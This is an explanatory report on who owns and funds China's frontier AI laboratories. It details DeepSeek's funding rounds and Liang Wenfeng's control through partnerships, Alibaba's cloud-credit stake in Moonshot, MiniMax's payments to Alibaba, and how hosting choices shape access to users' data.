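# Who owns and funds China's frontier AI laboratories, and what this means for data access and security

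## The laboratories, their owners and the terms used

A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models close to the best available. Nine organisations make up most of the field in China. Five are companies that exist to build models: DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Moonshot AI in Beijing, MiniMax and StepFun in Shanghai, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The other four are in-house teams at the internet groups Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Some of their models come close to the American ones. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the company said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

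### Who pays for them

DeepSeek's first funding came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023 by turning the fund's AI research unit into a separate company. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, judged that High-Flyer could fund years of research by itself, and DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026.

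Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu fund their AI teams from their own budgets. Investors can back Alibaba's Qwen models only by buying shares in Alibaba itself.

Venture firms and other companies funded the growth of Moonshot and StepFun. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). Z.ai and MiniMax have had public shareholders as well since they listed in Hong Kong, a day apart, in January 2026.

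State money is harder to classify because it is mixed with other kinds of funding. The National AI fund, a state fund of about 60 billion yuan, holds 0.3925% of DeepSeek, according to 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). A Shanghai city investment company has supported StepFun. Judging by public reports, none of the nine laboratories runs mainly on state capital. Tencent has its own AI team and has also invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun.

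| Laboratory | Legal form | Controlling party | Latest value and its date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese limited company | Liang Wenfeng, with about 67.4% | About US$86 billion, November 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Cayman Islands parent, moving into its Chinese company | Unclear from press reports; Yang Zhilin co-founded it | About US$50 billion, October 2026 |
| Z.ai | Chinese company with shares in Hong Kong | Unclear from press reports | About HK$185 billion, 1 December 2026 |
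| MiniMax | Cayman Islands company with shares in Hong Kong | Holders of shares with extra votes, usually founders | Nearly HK$150 billion, 10 June 2026; the shares have fallen steeply since |
| StepFun | Chinese joint-stock company, unlisted | Unclear from press reports; Yin Qi is chairman, Jiang Daxin chief executive | Up to US$12 billion, proposed in June 2026 |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu teams | Units of the parent group | The parent | No separate value |

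Liang's percentage and DeepSeek's value come from The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Moonshot was about to dissolve its Cayman holding company and move the investors' shares into its main Chinese company. 凤凰网's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) reported that StepFun had already done the same by June. The entry on MiniMax's votes is based only on the "-W" at the end of its Hong Kong share name, which the exchange uses to mark companies in which some shares carry more votes than others.

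The figures in the last column depend heavily on their dates. Z.ai was worth nearly HK$500 billion on 10 June 2026, according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), also the source of MiniMax's figure. Twelve days later, Feng (2026) reported double that in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*. By 1 December it had fallen to about HK$185 billion, according to *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), a market note on the German site AktienCheck. A valuation of Z.ai given without the month could therefore be wrong by a factor of five. MiniMax has fluctuated even more. Its shares peaked at HK$1,330 in March and had fallen 93% to HK$87.40 by the close on 25 November, before a new model sent them up again in the first days of December, according to 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*.

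StepFun's figure is weaker than the rest. It is a price that investors proposed for a share sale that has not happened.

### Stakes, votes and valuations

An economic stake is the share of a company's value that belongs to an investor, whether or not votes come with it. Voting control is the power to decide what the shareholders decide, such as who sits on the board. The two usually travel together, but a limited partnership can separate them. In that kind of vehicle one manager, the general partner, makes the decisions, and the limited partners only supply money. A post-money valuation is the value put on a company after a funding round, with the new money counted in. An invented example has all four:

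An investor puts 20 million yuan into a company worth 80 million, so the post-money valuation is 100 million and the investor's economic stake is 20%. The money goes in through a limited partnership that the founder manages, so the founder casts the votes on that 20%.

DeepSeek's second funding round worked much like this. The investors invested through a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which now owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. A company that Liang controls manages the partnership, though it supplied only 0.0001% of the partnership's money, according to 凤凰网's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). Tencent supplied 9.5653%, as much as any other investor in the partnership. This gives Tencent an economic stake of about 1.65% in DeepSeek from that round but no votes, because the manager casts them.

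A post-money valuation is also less reliable than it looks. It is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, but nobody has offered to buy the other shares at that price, and the newest ones may carry different rights.

### Owning, directing, obtaining data

Who owns a Chinese laboratory, who can direct it and who can obtain its data are separate questions, and the answer to one is weak evidence about the others. Arguments about these laboratories often conflate the three.

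StepFun's investors include Tencent and the venture firm Qiming. Day to day, Yin Qi, chairman since January 2026, handles strategy, fundraising and putting models into devices, while the founder, Jiang Daxin, runs research and operations, according to 虎嗅's *阶跃星辰* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the Communist Party's anti-corruption body announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party chief of Shanghai, who had made AI a centrepiece of the city's economic plans. StepFun halted its Hong Kong listing shortly afterwards, according to two people cited in a Reuters report published by The Standard as *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall* (2026). Reuters has not established any wrongdoing by the company. But its plans depended on the fate of a political patron, a risk that could not have been seen from a list of its shareholders.

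A shareholder in a laboratory has a claim on its profits and perhaps a vote, but neither gives access to the servers that store users' conversations. A government may be able to demand data from a company in which it owns no shares. Chinese regulators had opened a data-security probe into both DeepSeek and Moonshot by October 2026, according to a report by The Information that The Straits Times cited. If that report is right, the regulators did not need a controlling stake in either company to open the probe.

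Others can obtain users' data from a laboratory only if the laboratory has it, which depends on how people use the model. A hosted service is an app, website or programming interface that sends the user's text to computers run by the provider. The provider can store the text, and anyone with power over the provider can ask for it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download and run on their own computers. People who do this need not send any text to the laboratory. A downloaded model can still have built-in faults or biases, but that is a separate concern from who reads the conversations.

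Kimi K3 is open-weight, but most people who want to use it will do so on somebody else's machines because it is too large for a laptop. Even compressed to half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any laptop has. Moonshot's head of international business said the company works with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Nebius, according to wallstreet-online. A user's text goes to the cloud company if that company runs the model on its own servers, and to Moonshot if the user opens Moonshot's own app.

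A model can also change category. MiniMax released its M4 on 3 December 2026 as a hosted service, at 5 yuan per million tokens (word fragments) of input for customers in China. The company said it would publish the weights within weeks, after safety testing. Until then, every question put to M4 passes through a hosted service. Once the weights are published, some users will run the model themselves.

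How a laboratory earns its money is a better guide to data access than its list of owners. Z.ai and MiniMax both have public shareholders in Hong Kong, but their businesses handle data differently. *印奇挂帅后，阶跃星辰要做大模型第三股？* (董, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2025 Z.ai earned about 85% of its revenue from installations on customers' own premises, largely for government bodies and companies that worry about data security. These customers were largely keeping their data on their own systems. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue from consumer apps and most of its revenue abroad, so it was collecting text from foreign consumers.

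StepFun fits neither description. It says its models were in more than 42 million phones by early 2026, from brands such as OPPO and Honor. It charges phone makers a licence fee for what runs on the device and a usage fee for what runs in the cloud, so only some requests leave the phone. Huxiu (虎嗅) pointed out that the phone's owner may never have heard of StepFun.

### What each kind of source can prove

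Mainland Chinese companies have entries in a public registry, which commercial services such as Qichacha repackage. An entry is good evidence of who the registered shareholders are and what fraction each holds. DeepSeek's entry after 17 November 2026 lists five shareholders: a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en with 49.7020%, Liang himself with 25.6041%, Hangzhou Chengyan with 17.2650%, another investors' partnership with 7.0364%, and the National AI fund with 0.3925%. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for the laboratory, isn't a registered shareholder, although people often describe it as DeepSeek's owner.

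The registry does not give the purchase price. It lists Hangzhou Chengyan's holding as about 3.44 million yuan of registered capital, which is a formal figure. The press put the round at 100 billion yuan or more, nearly 30,000 times as much. Entries on a company's line of business also need careful reading. IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) noted that DeepSeek added telecommunications services to its registered activities on 24 November, but a company needs a separate licence to offer them, and the entry does not prove that DeepSeek has one. The mainland registry also does not cover the shareholders of a Cayman Islands parent, which is one reason Moonshot's ownership is so hard to establish.

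A prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, gives much more detail. The company is legally answerable for what is in it, and auditors have checked the accounts. For example, Tencent held 17.95% of the chipmaker Enflame after Enflame listed in Shanghai in September 2026, and sales linked to Tencent made up 83.79% of Enflame's 2025 revenue, according to The Standard's *Tencent-backed Enflame triples in Shanghai debut as China AI chip bets surge* (2026). The shareholding alone makes Tencent look like a large minority investor, but the sales figure suggests that Enflame would find it very hard to go against Tencent's wishes. Among the five independent laboratories, only Z.ai and MiniMax have had to publish a prospectus for a completed listing. Moonshot has filed one confidentially, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg.

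A listed company that has bought a stake in a private laboratory may report the holding in its accounts, though usually only if the sum is large enough to matter to its shareholders. Such a filing is reliable evidence of that company's stake but contains little about the laboratory's other investors.

Most of what the public knows about deal terms comes from unnamed people talking to reporters, a weaker kind of source. They may well be right, and there is often no other source on private contracts, but they may also be bankers or investors with a stake in the figures they give. What they say about plans goes out of date fastest. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that StepFun might apply to list that day, and by December the listing was on hold.

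Registry entries can sometimes be used to check what unnamed sources say. In June 2026, people familiar with DeepSeek's first round said that most outside backers had invested through a partnership that Liang manages, while the National AI fund had invested directly, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The November entries are consistent with that account. They also roughly support the reported valuation. Unnamed people said DeepSeek was worth about 615.5 billion yuan after raising 100 to 105.5 billion, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The newly registered shares are 17.4% of the company, which implies a valuation of 574 to 605 billion yuan, slightly below the reported figure. The same people also said that first-round investors had agreed to hold their stakes for five years, which no registry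 entry can confirm.

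## DeepSeek: from hedge-fund money to outside investors

Liang Wenfeng and two classmates from Zhejiang University founded the hedge fund manager High-Flyer in February 2016. Most of the money that a hedge fund trades belongs to its clients. The manager earns a fee and usually a share of the gains, and High-Flyer could spend that income on AI. High-Flyer returned 56.6% in 2025 and managed about US$10 billion by that December. At that return, a manager that keeps a fifth of the gains, a common rate in the industry, earns about US$113 million on every US$1 billion it invests, so a good year could pay for a lot of research.

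High-Flyer was buying large computers well before DeepSeek existed. In 2020 it built Fire-Flyer I, a deep-learning supercomputer that cost about 200 million yuan. A year later it replaced it with Fire-Flyer II, which cost 1 billion yuan and held 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. By then all of High-Flyer's trading strategies used AI, so the cluster was useful for trading and might also be useful for the work DeepSeek later took on.

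But trading is an unsteady way to fund a laboratory. At the end of 2021, High-Flyer issued a public statement about its losses after more than 100 of its products fell by over 10%. Its funds lagged the Chinese market again after regulators cracked down on quantitative trading in February 2024.

In April 2023, High-Flyer announced a new research body for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities, and said the work would not be used for stock trading. DeepSeek was established as a company that July. In August, it set its registered capital at 10 million yuan and recorded the partnership Ningbo Cheng'en as its investor, according to Exovera's profile of DeepSeek (2025).

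Accounts differ on whose money funded DeepSeek. Reuters sources cited in The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek to raise fresh capital at US$74 billion valuation* (2026) said that Liang largely funded it through High-Flyer. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that DeepSeek had relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth. Both accounts can be true if High-Flyer paid its profits out to Liang and he then put them into DeepSeek. The difference would matter to High-Flyer's other owners, who helped fund DeepSeek by Reuters' account.

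### Liang's stake before the outsiders came

Until April 2026, Liang held 1% of DeepSeek in his own name, and Ningbo Cheng'en, which he controls but does not fully own, held 99%. That month DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liang took all of the new shares. His direct stake rose to 34%, and Cheng'en's fell to 66%.

Reports of his total stake at this time range from 84% to 90%. *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*, an article in the Chinese-language World Journal (世界新聞網), put it at 84.29% and his share of the votes at 100%. People familiar with the first funding round told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that he had held nearly 90%. The two figures probably describe the company before and after the April change. If Liang owns 84.13% of Cheng'en, his total stake was 84.29% before the change (1% plus 84.13% of 99%) and 89.5% afterwards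 (34% plus 84.13% of 66%).

The same assumption also gives the two later figures that The Straits Times took from registry filings, 81.65% in June and 67.4% in November. Since one number for Cheng'en fits all four reports, that number is very likely right.

| Stage | Registered capital (million yuan) | Liang's direct stake | Liang's total economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 change | 10.00 | 1% | 84.29% |
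| After the April change | 15.00 | 34% | 89.5% (calculated) |
| After the first round, June | 16.45 | 31.0% (calculated) | 81.65% |
| After the second round, November | 19.92 | 25.6% | 67.4% |

The April change therefore moved about five percentage points of the company's value from Cheng'en's other partners to Liang. Commentators paid more attention to the votes. Under Chinese company law, major decisions such as a merger or a change to a company's charter need two-thirds of the votes, so anyone with more than a third can block them. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* presented the 34% as a veto Liang had secured before investors arrived.

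That reading is doubtful, because Liang already had all the votes and a personal veto would help him only if he lost control of Cheng'en. The veto also lasted only about two months, until the June round took his direct stake below a third. Since then, his control has depended on managing the partnerships that hold most of the other shares.

### The terms of the June round

DeepSeek began looking for outside money in April 2026. The Information attributed the decision to DeepSeek's alarm at Mythos, a model from the American laboratory Anthropic. Reuters cited the rising cost of keeping up with competitors. These explanations can both be true, since a stronger competitor makes keeping up more expensive.

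Investors' interest pushed DeepSeek's valuation from around US$10 billion at the start of talks to above US$50 billion two months later, according to TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026). Liang put in 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised. Tencent contributed 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and the online retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital 3 billion each, according to 聯合新聞網's *首輪融資 DeepSeek傳獲2200億投資*, a Taiwanese article based on The Information's reporting.

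Nearly all the outsiders had to invest through a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, structured like the one DeepSeek used for the second round. Hangzhou Chengce, a company 99% owned by Liang, manages both partnerships, according to registry records cited in Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026).

The outside investors cannot sell their stakes for five years, until about June 2031, and do not expect board seats. They get financial information ahead of others and the right to invest in later rounds before newcomers. People close to Liang told The Information that the lock-up was meant to keep out anyone seeking a quick profit.

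The Information got the deal's terms from two people with direct knowledge of it. Reuters could not immediately verify the terms, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The Wall Street Journal then heard about the partnership and the lock-up from its own sources, but the registry can confirm only the partnership.

Liang's team also reportedly demanded the real identities of the limited partners in every participating fund, so that shares would not end up with unknown parties. The demand makes sense because the chains of ownership are long. For example, Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, has money in DeepSeek through a subsidiary that invested in a private-equity fund, which a list of the funds alone would not have revealed.

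### The exception for the national AI fund

The National AI fund, which invested directly, got better terms. According to The Information's sources, it has voting rights and can sell its stake at any time. It paid about 1 billion yuan. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) gives a more exact figure of 980 million.

The fund had at one point planned to lead the round, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. The Financial Times had reported in May that a different state investor, the chip-industry fund known as the Big Fund, was in talks to lead. Either the state switched funds during the negotiations or the two newspapers heard about separate approaches. Liang ended up as the largest investor. In *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, Jiang and Chen interpreted this as a way for him to keep steering the company after outsiders invested.

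The reports do not establish who decided on the smaller sum, so they don't show that Liang turned the state down. Tencent paid ten times as much as the state fund but got no votes, so the fund must have received better terms because of its state ties rather than the size of its investment. Its votes are still far too few to block anything.

### What the first 50 billion yuan bought

Calculating a percentage stake in DeepSeek requires a valuation, and the press reported several. Reuters' sources put the post-money valuation at about 450 billion yuan, while Jiang and Chen's source said 400 billion. The best figure comes from Korrun, which had to disclose its investment because it is publicly listed. Its filing valued DeepSeek at more than 350 billion yuan after it raised about 50 billion, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026).

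According to the registry, DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million yuan in April to 16.447 million after the round. The additional 1.447 million is 8.8% of the new total. Dividing 50 by 350 suggests that the round's investors bought a larger share, about 14%.

The difference is the 20 billion yuan of his own money that Liang put in. The total raised was closer to 51 billion yuan, and outsiders supplied about 31 billion of it. If 31 billion bought 8.8%, the whole company was worth about 352 billion, almost exactly what Korrun's filing implies. The outsiders' money thus accounts for all the shares that DeepSeek issued in June, leaving none for Liang's 20 billion.

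The registry shows Liang receiving new shares only once in 2026, in April, when he took a third of the company. If he paid the 20 billion yuan for that third, the price valued DeepSeek at 60 billion yuan, or nearly US$9 billion, close to the US$10 billion at which the talks began. He would then have paid about a fifth as much per share as the outside investors. He may instead have put the money in without taking shares for it. We can't tell from these figures which happened, but either way Liang's 20 billion yuan investment in the round was on very different terms from Tencent's 10 billion.

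### The pause and the second round

Within weeks DeepSeek was raising money again. Reuters reported that it wanted up to 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion. Fan and Li (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that in late July the company told some would-be investors they would not be signing agreements in the coming days after all. Online posts had circulated an apparent transcript of Liang talking to investors about China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but its sources said Liang's frustration over the leak was part of the reason for the pause.

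The pause lasted a month at most. DeepSeek's new investment partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, dates from August, and on 25 August The Information described the round as moving ahead at full speed. The founder had suspended a deal of this size because of a leak and the investors still waited, which shows his great bargaining power. DeepSeek also hardly negotiated the final terms and gave investors little material to study, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, as relayed in 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*.

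By mid-October the round had doubled to about 100 billion yuan, while the pre-money valuation (the company's value before the new investment) stayed at about 500 billion, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* (2026). Such demand would normally push up the price, but DeepSeek sold more shares instead, which reduced Liang's stake. He now has 67.4% of the company, and would have kept about 74% if it had raised only 50 billion at the same price.

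The Information reported the final figures at the end of October: 105.5 billion yuan from about 30 investors, at a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. Chinese-language media repeated the report widely, and 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場* relayed its list of contributions. According to that list, Tencent put in 10 billion yuan, CATL and its chairman together put in another 10 billion, China Mobile and the state-owned broker CITIC Securities put in 8 billion each, and the venture firm Monolith put in 7.5 billion.

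The 615.5 billion yuan valuation is probably 10 billion too high. Adding the 105.5 billion raised to the pre-money valuation of 500 billion gives 605.5 billion, and the registry figures give the same result. If Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought its registered 9.5653% of Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership took in about 104.5 billion in total. It spent that on 17.265% of DeepSeek, which values the whole company at 605.5 billion. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* cites a market report of 607.8 billion. An error of under 2% hardly matters to anyone's stake.

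### From the headline percentages to stakes in DeepSeek

Headlines about the November registry entry reported a 21.1% rise in DeepSeek's registered capital. That rise is measured against the old total, so the new capital makes up 17.4% of the enlarged total (21.1 out of 121.1), and the 21.1% figure is not the new investors' stake.

Tencent holds around 4% of DeepSeek in total. It invested 10 billion yuan in the first round in June for about 2.9% of the company, which the second round diluted to about 2.4%. It also holds 9.57% of Hangzhou Chengyan, equal to another 1.65% of DeepSeek. CATL, which invested half as much as Tencent in June, holds around 2.8% of DeepSeek in total.

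State-linked investors supplied 2% of the first round and 27% of the second, according to The Information. In the first round, that was 1 billion of the 50 billion yuan raised, all from the national AI fund, and it bought less than 0.3% of DeepSeek. In the second, it was about 28.5 billion of 105.5 billion yuan, which bought 4.7%. Together, the state-linked investors in both rounds therefore own just under 5% of the company.

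The investors behind that 5% have almost no votes of their own. China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities and the others invested through Hangzhou Chengyan. Only the national AI fund casts its own votes, which are 0.3925% of the total. Liang casts the remaining 99.6% through his own shares, Cheng'en and the two investor partnerships. Guancha reported that some state investors stayed out of the round because they would not accept this structure.

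The fund very probably bought more of DeepSeek directly in the second round, for about as much as it spent in June. Its first investment of 980 million yuan bought about 0.28%, which the second round should have diluted to 0.23%, but the fund now holds 0.3925%. The additional 0.16% would have cost about 1 billion yuan at the second-round price. That matches the gap between the 105.5 billion yuan reported for the round and the 104.5 billion that Hangzhou Chengyan took in.

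The reliability of the 27% figure depends on which investors count as the state. China Mobile clearly does. A private venture fund that has raised some of its money from a city government is harder to classify, and sorting investors by name would count it as private. Listed companies also hold stakes indirectly, through investors named in the registry. The question-and-answer site Zhihu announced on 23 November that it had a share in the Monolith fund that invested in DeepSeek, according to IT之家's *知乎宣布间接投资 DeepSeek，股价应声大涨 10%* (2026). Zhihu owns only part of the fund, which holds 7.174% of Hangzhou Chengyan and therefore about 1.2% of DeepSeek. Zhihu's Hong Kong shares still rose 10% the day after the announcement.

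### Influence without votes

An investor with no vote can still matter to DeepSeek as a customer or a supplier. Tencent added DeepSeek's models to its Yuanbao app in February 2025, more than a year before it invested. Yicai pointed out that China Mobile and China Telecom connect cloud services with corporate customers. The phone maker Vivo can offer its users a model, and CATL sells energy storage, which data centres need. If one of these companies wanted something from DeepSeek, the business relationship would probably give it more influence than a stake of one or two percent.

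First-round investors reportedly see DeepSeek's finances before others do, which also gives them a way to press management even though they cannot outvote it. Some have already urged DeepSeek to find more ways to charge for its products, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Liang told investors that research came before profit and that DeepSeek would keep developing open-source models.

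Revenue has since grown fast. DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information. In September Liang told investors that annualised revenue had reached US$1 billion, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Pressure from investors may have contributed, but so may computing bills, which would have pushed DeepSeek to earn more whoever owned it.

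The state's informal influence is even harder to measure. DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers make their products run large models better, which fits Beijing's aim of technological self-sufficiency. DeepSeek also has its own reason to do this, because American export controls limit the chips it can buy. The work began before any state fund owned a share, so the shareholding cannot have caused it.

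### The planned listing in Shanghai

DeepSeek intends to list shares on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. In July it was working with accountants to finish its financial report by the end of December and planned to file for the listing in late 2026 or early 2027, according to sources in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek preparing for IPO filing as soon as end-2026* (2026). Mint's *China's DeepSeek Prepares to List Shares in Shanghai Next Year* gave the second quarter of 2027 as the earliest date for the listing. By October, the Wall Street Journal's sources were giving early 2027 as the listing date. All of these dates come from unnamed people, some of whom said the plans could change.

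The preparations for the listing are easier to confirm than the dates. In September DeepSeek hired its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former venture capitalist. It has also engaged CITIC Securities to prepare the listing, according to 郑, citing a person with knowledge of the matter who confirmed this to National Business Daily. CITIC Securities' investment arm owns 7.65% of Hangzhou Chengyan, or about 1.3% of DeepSeek, so the bank advising on the sale also gains from a high price.

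Bloomberg calculated in November that DeepSeek was worth US$86 billion, which is 86 times the annualised revenue that Liang reported in September. That valuation already reflects expectations of a lot of growth.

A listing alone would not threaten Liang's control. If new shares made up a tenth of the enlarged company and each carried one vote, his share of the votes would fall from 99.6% to about 90%, well above the two-thirds needed for major decisions. But the partnerships could change before the listing. The Standard reported that DeepSeek expects to complete a corporate restructuring before it files, and the prospectus would have to state who votes the investors' shares afterwards.

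## Technology groups and venture firms as investors

High-Flyer's trading income let DeepSeek operate without outside investors for three years. Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun had no such income, and much of their early money came from China's internet groups. Between 2017 and 2019, foreign investors such as Tiger Global and SoftBank, along with many Chinese venture firms, had competed with those groups for stakes in Chinese AI companies. Worsening US-China relations and a slump in Chinese venture capital then removed much of that competition, according to *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, a May 2024 Financial Times report reposted by Futu.

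### What each side gets

A technology group can fund a laboratory with resources that a venture firm does not have. The most valuable is computing power, because American export controls make advanced Nvidia chips scarce in China. One Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times that computing was worth more than cash because a cluster of 10,000 processors was hard to find. Alibaba's cloud business had more than 230,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Fights Tencent for Dominance Over AI in China* (2025). Reuters, relaying Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported in July 2026 that Moonshot was using about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba. The sources said that this cluster supplies a key portion of the computing for the Kimi models, and that Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud.

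Some groups offer access to customers instead. Xiaohongshu, a social media company, proposed to promote start-ups' products on its app in exchange for shares, two people told the Financial Times. Device makers can put a laboratory's models into their products. KrASIA's *StepFun nears USD 2.5 billion pre-IPO round as industrial investors join* argued that such investments could tie StepFun more closely to its backers' technology and supply chains.

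In return the group gets shares, a cloud customer and models for its own products. It may also hope to get new models before its competitors do, but the published terms of MiniMax's sales to Alibaba don't include early access. *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a MiniMax circular to its shareholders, states that Alibaba pays MiniMax's standard rates and that the companies plan to use MiniMax's speech models in Alibaba's media services and its text models in Alibaba's software.

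### How Alibaba paid for its stake in Moonshot

In February 2024 Alibaba led a funding round of about US$1 billion that valued Moonshot at US$2.5 billion, up from US$300 million at its first funding round, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba leads record deal to create US$2.5bil China AI firm* (2024).

Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* says the company invested about US$0.8 billion in Moonshot for a stake of about 36%. Alibaba received preferred stock, whose holders usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or fails. Two people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that just under half of the investment was cloud credit rather than cash. The annual report does not give this breakdown.

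Suppose the credit was US$380 million, a figure chosen to fit "just under half". The deal would then work like this:

1. Moonshot issues the preferred shares, and Alibaba commits US$800 million.
2. Alibaba pays US$420 million in cash. It puts the other US$380 million in an escrow account, which holds money for an agreed purpose, so this part never reaches Moonshot.
3. Moonshot trains its models on Alibaba's servers, and Alibaba collects its fees from the escrow account.
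4. Alibaba records the fees as cloud revenue and keeps the shares.

Microsoft and Amazon have made similar deals with American laboratories, but they give the laboratories cash, which the laboratories agree to spend on their cloud services. One person told the Financial Times that Alibaba provides the cloud services directly, without handing over cash first.

The US$380 million that returns to Alibaba is revenue, not profit, because Alibaba has to run the servers. If each dollar of computing it sells costs it 70 cents to provide (also an invented figure), the credit costs it US$266 million and the whole stake US$686 million. The true cost of the credit would be the full US$380 million if another customer would have paid full price for the same chips, and much less if the chips would have stood idle. Alibaba had good reason to find a user for the chips quickly, because its cloud business had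 been growing slowly since 2022 and the chips would lose value once Nvidia released better ones.

The cloud credit also makes Moonshot's US$2.5 billion valuation harder to interpret, because the valuation counts the credit at face value even though Moonshot could spend it only with Alibaba. Part of the growth in Alibaba's cloud revenue came from its own investment.

Alibaba's stake does not quite match the price either. At a post-money valuation of US$2.5 billion, US$800 million buys 32%, not 36%. Alibaba may have bought some of its shares earlier and more cheaply. At the US$300 million valuation, about US$20 million would have covered the difference, even after dilution in the February round.

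### MiniMax's payments to Alibaba

MiniMax's circular shows that a laboratory can end up paying its investor after the investment. Alibaba owns at least 10% of MiniMax, so Hong Kong's exchange treats it as a connected party and requires MiniMax to publish what it pays Alibaba and set a yearly cap on those payments.

| Period | MiniMax paid Alibaba for cloud services (US$ million) | Alibaba paid MiniMax for use of its models (US$ million) |
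|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| 2024 | 10.0 | 0.03 |
| 2025 | 75.9 | 0.34 |
| First half of 2026 | 75.6 | 0.50 |
| Proposed cap, 2026 | 300 | 7.5 |
| Proposed cap, 2027 | 400 | 22 |
| Proposed cap, 2028 | 500 | 33 |

In the first half of 2026, MiniMax paid Alibaba about 150 times as much as Alibaba paid it. The cloud bill for 2025 equalled 30% of MiniMax's research and development spending.

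Much of the money for MiniMax's coming bills will come from other investors. In July 2026 MiniMax sold new shares and convertible bonds, and it plans to spend about US$1.62 billion of the proceeds on computing and model research by the end of 2027. MiniMax's independent financial adviser assumed, when checking the 2026 cap, that 30% of this spending would go to Alibaba, which would be about US$486 million.

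Alibaba's stake in MiniMax could be worth more or less than its cloud sales to the company, depending on MiniMax's share price. At HK$268, the price of the new shares MiniMax sold in July, the 11.36% stake Alibaba held in August was worth about US$1.36 billion, more than the US$1.2 billion total of the three proposed caps on cloud sales. At HK$87.40, which 证券时报 reported as the closing price on 25 November, the same shares were worth about US$440 million, slightly more than the cap for 2027 alone. The comparison uses Alibaba's cloud revenue rather than its profit, and MiniMax may spend less than the caps allow.

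ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* contrasted the many circular deals in American AI with China, where cash is tighter and state funds play a major part. The Moonshot deal was still circular, since Alibaba's own money came back to it as revenue. The MiniMax payments are harder to classify because MiniMax was already an Alibaba Cloud customer before Alibaba invested, and it would need to buy computing from some provider anyway. Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, said in 2024 that half of China's generative AI companies used its cloud, so a company did not need Alibaba as a shareholder to become its customer.

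### Who owns parts of which laboratory

Tencent has invested in all five independent laboratories, including DeepSeek. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. Only the stakes in MiniMax are known with much precision, because its listing required it to publish them.

| Investor | Moonshot | MiniMax | Z.ai | StepFun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | About 36% in fiscal 2024; current stake unknown | 11.36%, August 2026 | Yes, size unknown | – |
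| Tencent | Yes, size unknown | 2.37%, January 2026 | Yes, size unknown | Yes, size unknown |
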